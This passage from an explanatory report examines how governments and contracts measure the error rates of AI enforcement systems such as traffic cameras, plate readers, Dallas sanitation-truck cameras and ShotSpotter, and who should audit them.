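The dispute has since moved to the courts. Freeman (2026), in *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, says police prosecutors abandoned hundreds of contested camera cases because they saw no reasonable prospect of conviction. She is the opposition's road safety spokeswoman and was attacking the government. The minister declined to give her the number of withdrawn cases, citing the complexity of the question.

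### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

A wrong ticket shows up in appeal statistics only if the driver appeals. In this invented example, three cities each send 10,000 tickets. Drivers in each city appeal 2 percent of correct tickets, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tickets | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Share of wrong tickets that drivers appeal | 40% | 8% | 40% |
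| Successful appeals | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| All appeals | 390 | 230 | 238 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 17% | 17% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all tickets | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| True error rate | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Cities B and C have the same appeal results, although B makes five times as many errors. Cities A and B have the same error rate, but A's appeal results look much worse, perhaps because it lets drivers appeal online in five minutes. A city could improve its appeal results just by making appeals harder.

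Real programs vary just as much. The first two rows below cover New York's bus lanes in 2022 and 2023. The figures for Adelaide's parking camera cars in 2024–25 come from techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026).

| Program | Tickets | Challenged | Canceled | Share of challenges | Share of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, cameras on buses | 229,442 | 31,824 | 13,127 | 41% | 5.7% |
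| New York, fixed cameras | 1,248,543 | 102,127 | 19,258 | 19% | 1.5% |
| Western Australia, seatbelts | About 53,000 | 3,381 | About 2,050 | 61% | 3.9% |
| Adelaide, parking | 31,373 | 2,199 | 563 | 26% | 1.8% |

Only 5.7 percent of New York's bus camera tickets were overturned, but 41 percent of challenges succeeded, so defenders and critics of the cameras can each cite a figure that supports them. The true error rate would be 5.7 percent if every unchallenged ticket was right, and 41 percent if unchallenged tickets were wrong as often as challenged ones. It is probably much closer to the lower figure, since drivers with a good case are more likely to object. Neither figure is a firm limit, because hearing officers also make mistakes. Han, for example, had trouble winning despite having parked legally.

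Some of the difference between programs comes from how easily drivers can gather evidence. An Adelaide driver may not learn of a parking fine for two weeks, and by then the car has moved and a temporary sign may be gone. South Australia's government has proposed that an inspector leave a notice on the car or hand it to the driver, so that the driver can photograph the signs on the spot. If this happens, more appeals may succeed even if the cameras make no more errors.

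A cancellation can also be unrelated to what the driver did. Police in South Australia withdrew 8,383 fines from mobile speed cameras because they had not tested the cameras when the rules required, according to Tiền Phong's *Hủy hơn 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì sai quy trình*. They maintained that the cameras had worked and the drivers had been speeding. They canceled only unpaid fines, and more than 70,000 people who had already paid got no refund. Counting withdrawals as errors would therefore include thousands of fines that may have been accurate and leave out most of the fines with the same legal defect.

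A random sample of tickets gives a much better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. Suppose a city picks 400 tickets at random, sends someone to check the signs and curb at each place, and finds that 20 were wrong. The error rate is about 5 percent, give or take 2 percentage points, regardless of how many drivers appealed. The visits should happen soon after the tickets are issued, and staff should also check work permits and other records of temporary changes.

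Appeals are still useful for finding errors that cluster. A map error like the one on East 79th Street keeps producing wrong tickets at the same place, so even a low appeal rate can expose it. If a city normally cancels one ticket a month on a block and suddenly gets twelve credible objections there, someone should inspect the signs before the city issues more tickets. An agency that records only "dismissed," without the camera, location and reason, loses this information.

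### Notices and citations in Dallas

Dallas uses cameras to check properties rather than cars. In December 2025 the city council approved AI cameras on the trucks that collect brush and bulky trash, partly to combat illegal dumping and enforce the city's property rules, according to the City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025). GovTech's *Dallas to Test AI Camera System on Sanitation Trucks* reports that the city planned to install 100 cameras gradually during 2026 and have code compliance staff review what the cameras found.

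The program has since produced almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations, a ratio of about 1.4 percent. The low citation count could mean that the notices worked, since the city has no need to cite an owner who cuts the grass or removes the trash after receiving one. It does not show that the other notices were wrong.

It could also mean that many were wrong. Here are two invented explanations for the same count, with 4,000 notices for simplicity:

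| What happened after the notice | Mostly correct notices | Mostly wrong notices |
|---|---|---|
| Owner fixed a real problem | 3,543 | 943 |
| Owner ignored a real problem and got a citation | 57 | 57 |
| There was no violation | 400 | 3,000 |
| Precision of the notices | 90% | 25% |

To find out which is closer to the truth, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the properties as soon as the city issued the notices. If they came three weeks later, a clean yard could mean either that the notice was wrong or that the owner had since cleaned up. To look for missed violations, inspectors would also need to visit some properties that got no notice on the same truck routes.

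Even then, the precision of the notices would measure the cameras and the reviewers together. Suppose the cameras flagged 10,000 properties, staff rejected 6,000 of them, and 3,600 of the remaining 4,000 really had a violation. The notices would be 90 percent correct, but the cameras alone could have been right as little as 36 percent of the time. Dallas would need to keep the rejected images and check a sample to tell whether staff were rejecting false alarms or real violations.

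## Laws and contracts that require a check

US transit agencies must send people to count passengers before they rely on automatic counters, and water systems must inspect a random sample of the pipes they list as safe. Both rules set a sample size. General laws on government AI cover many more systems but rarely specify what an agency must compare them with.

### The rules for US federal agencies

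*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced a 2024 memorandum and sets the current rules for US federal agencies. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including law enforcement systems that track private vehicles over time, identify suspects or detect weapons. City police don't have to follow the memorandum, even if they use the same cameras as a federal agency.

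| What the agency must do | Operative words | Who does it, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system before using it | Tests must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" | The agency, once |
| Get a review of its impact assessment | "an independent reviewer within the agency" | A colleague who did not help develop the system, before deployment |
| Monitor the system in use | "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible" | The agency, at no set interval |
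| Stop if it has not done these things | "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" | The agency |

An agency could meet the first duty by driving test cars past its cameras, but it could also run the software on stored images that its staff have labeled. If it has no access to the vendor's model, it may send the vendor test data and have the vendor run the test and return the results. Only the advice on procurement mentions testing "in real-world conditions," and there Vought encourages it "where practicable" but does not require it.

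The memorandum also sets no maximum error rate. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level," but each agency decides what level is appropriate. A license plate reader whose alerts were wrong 71 percent of the time, as Roseville's were, could arguably comply if a federal agency had tested it, documented the result and had an official sign off on the risk.

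Agencies can avoid the duties in three ways. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency can also determine that a listed use isn't high-impact because the output isn't a principal basis for any decision. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and determination. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a driver misidentified by a plate reader can't use it to demand a test.

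A draft of the 2024 memorandum came closer than the final version to requiring an outside check. EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy, praised the draft for requiring "ongoing and independent AI testing," according to its *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back four others. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but the agency's inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring was still in development.

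The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some AI uses as not high-impact, which ended the duty to test them. The two uses that Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so that change may well have been right. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general has since called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

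The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. One of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has a license plate reader that became operational in September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that ICE moved the reader back to "pilot" without giving a reason and deleted its entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress." A tool can still be a pilot after ten months, but ICE published nothing to show that this one was limited in scale or duration. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards, and the license plate reader entry supports that argument.

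An agency can comply fully with such a requirement by completing only the paperwork. The inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examined five high-impact systems that help the agency select its work. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests. Staff told the investigators they had checked the data and found it fit for use. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

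Those documents still won't show whether the software picks the right tax returns. To find out, the IRS has to audit returns that the software flagged and some that it didn't. A legal duty to test the software does little if the agency can't do those audits. One IRS official told the Government Accountability Office that the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because there may be nobody left to do the audits, FedScoop reports.

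The same inspector general found more in another case by examining the records themselves. ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of more than 1.2 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. The Associated Press' *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* reports that the automated matching labeled some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid. A review of whether the IRS had filled in the right forms might have missed this.

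### Europe and Washington State

The EU's AI Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, which can be a public agency. The provider of a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It must also "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. The deployer must monitor the system according to those instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. The provider must design the system so that these people can stay aware of automation bias.

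The EU AI Act does not require anyone to visit a street or field to check a record. The provider largely chooses the accuracy measure and, for most high-risk uses outside biometrics, assesses its own compliance. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but each member country decides whether and how much to fine public authorities.

The duties also don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as policing and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they may not cover many of the systems that cities use. The list includes identifying people's faces from a distance but doesn't mention license plate readers or parking cameras. The Act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative systems from the law enforcement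 category, so the French software used to find swimming pools is probably exempt.

Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition by state and local agencies is narrower but more demanding. Before an agency uses such a system, it must publish a report that includes the "rate of false matches" and explains how it will deal with independently determined error rates above 1 percent, and it must update the report every two years. If the results will affect people's legal rights, the agency must first test the system in "operational conditions." Vendors must provide technical access for independent tests, which neither the federal memorandum nor most city contracts guarantee.

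The Washington law has gaps too. It covers false matches but not missed ones, and its 1 percent threshold can be very loose. If the threshold means 1 percent of the people scanned, a camera that scans 100,000 faces could produce 1,000 false alarms without exceeding it. An agency above the threshold has to explain its response but doesn't have to switch the system off.

### Terms that make a check possible

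A city that no such law covers can still require a check in its contract. New York's agreement for ShotSpotter, as quoted by New York City Comptroller auditors, promises that 90 percent of "unsuppressed, outdoor gunfire incidents" will be "detected and located within 25 meters" of the shot. The promise covers only standard commercial rounds larger than .25 caliber, so a shot from a .22 pistol doesn't count.

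The formula used to score the company counts every alert as a success and has no term for location, so an alert that sends officers 200 meters from the shooting can count the same as one that sends them to the right door. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, Brad Lander, then the New York City comptroller, said that the contract gave the company "no incentive" to correct false positives. He was right about the incentive, but he counted every unconfirmed alert as a false alarm when he put false positives at nearly 87 percent.

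The penalty for missing the target is small. If the company falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. Manhattan's score was below 90 percent in January through April, June, July, September and December of 2022, but the target took effect only in March. If the contract uses calendar quarters, the company owed credits for the second and third quarters but not for the first or fourth, when it missed the target only once each. The three-year renewal in 2021 cost $22 million, so falling short in all five boroughs for a whole quarter would cost the company about $280,000, or 15 percent of its fee for that quarter.

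A better contract would set minimums for precision and detection rate and require enough checks to measure both. In a hypothetical contract for license plate readers, at least 80 percent of alerts must be correct, and someone checks 100 random alerts each quarter. A system that is right only 75 percent of the time would still pass about one time in seven, and one that is right 85 percent of the time would fail about one time in fifteen. Checking 300 alerts would cut those chances to about 3 percent and 1 percent. To measure the detection rate, the city would also need to drive some test cars with listed plates past the cameras. Otherwise the vendor could reach 80 percent by raising the alert threshold until the system missed most wanted cars.

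The contract should also require the system to pass a test on local streets before the city pays in full. The test sites need to be random, and the vendor must not change the settings afterwards. The wording of the standard also matters, because under New York's standard the company could argue that blanks aren't "standard commercially available rounds" and that a trial using them, like Redwood City's, doesn't bind it.

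New York's police don't know where the sensors are, but the city can test at random sites without that information. According to ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*, the company keeps the locations secret to protect the people who let it use their buildings and to prevent vandalism. Those are fair reasons not to publish a map, but the comptroller's staff had trouble verifying where the police had placed coverage. The contract could let an auditor see the locations in confidence.

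Access to rejected events is harder to arrange. New York's staff couldn't look at the speeding events that the camera contractor had rejected, and the same problem arises with sounds that a gunshot detection company dismisses. Auditors can find missed gunshots among those sounds only if someone keeps the audio. At the company's request, the Policing Project at New York University examined whether the sensors could pick up private conversations. It found a limited risk and recommended, among other things, that the company store less audio and refuse requests for it. The company says it adopted the recommendations. It could keep a random sample of clips, each a few seconds long, and let an auditor hear them only at its office. This would allow a check without creating an archive of street conversations.

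Finally, the city needs both the right and the duty to publish the results. The comptroller asked New York's police to publish misses and the share of alerts that officers confirmed. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but warned that people unfamiliar with the data "could misinterpret the information." That risk is real, as the 87 percent figure shows, but the department could reduce it by publishing unconfirmed and unfounded alerts separately. The department already had the records. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defense organization, obtained its tracking data and found that it went back to 2015.

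### Who should do the checking

Checking costs the vendor least, because it has the images or recordings, knows when it changed the software and could run tests every day. But it loses money if it finds too many errors, and it can choose a measure that it will pass. Hiring a consultant doesn't remove this conflict of interest. When ShotSpotter paid Edgeworth to check its 97 percent figure, Edgeworth worked from errors that customers had reported.

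The department that uses the system has people on the street and understands the evidence. New York's police were right, for example, that a missing shell casing doesn't prove a false alarm. But a department that chose a system and has defended it in public may not want to learn that it works badly. The police said they couldn't evaluate ShotSpotter before the contract ended, although the auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. Federal agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the office that wants a tool also helps decide whether it is high-impact.

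An auditor has less at stake and can demand records that a vendor would withhold. But audits are slow. New York's audit covered data through June 2023, and the police sent their final response a year later. The auditors also had to match two databases by hand to find out how long officers spent on alerts. They could not block a bad system, because the comptroller can refuse to register a contract only on procedural grounds. Elected auditors also have an incentive to favor an alarming number.

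An outside laboratory or engineering firm can supply skills an auditor lacks, but it costs more and depends on its client. At the rate Virginia's contractor quoted, 40 hours of labeled traffic video costs $42,000. Baltimore hired URS, which found an error rate above 10 percent, but the city controlled the report and kept the result from the public, so the firm's independence did little to help drivers.

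These jobs can be split between organizations. An auditor or laboratory could choose the random cases and publish the results, while the department's staff did the searching. In New York, 1 percent of the annual ShotSpotter fee would be about $73,000. At the $72 an hour that Boston pays for its fare staff, that would buy about 1,000 hours, enough for a 50-minute second search after each of 100 unconfirmed alerts a month. Police officers may cost more. The vendor should learn which alerts were in the sample only after the search. It should then be able to dispute individual results, because a searcher who overlooks a casing could cost it money.
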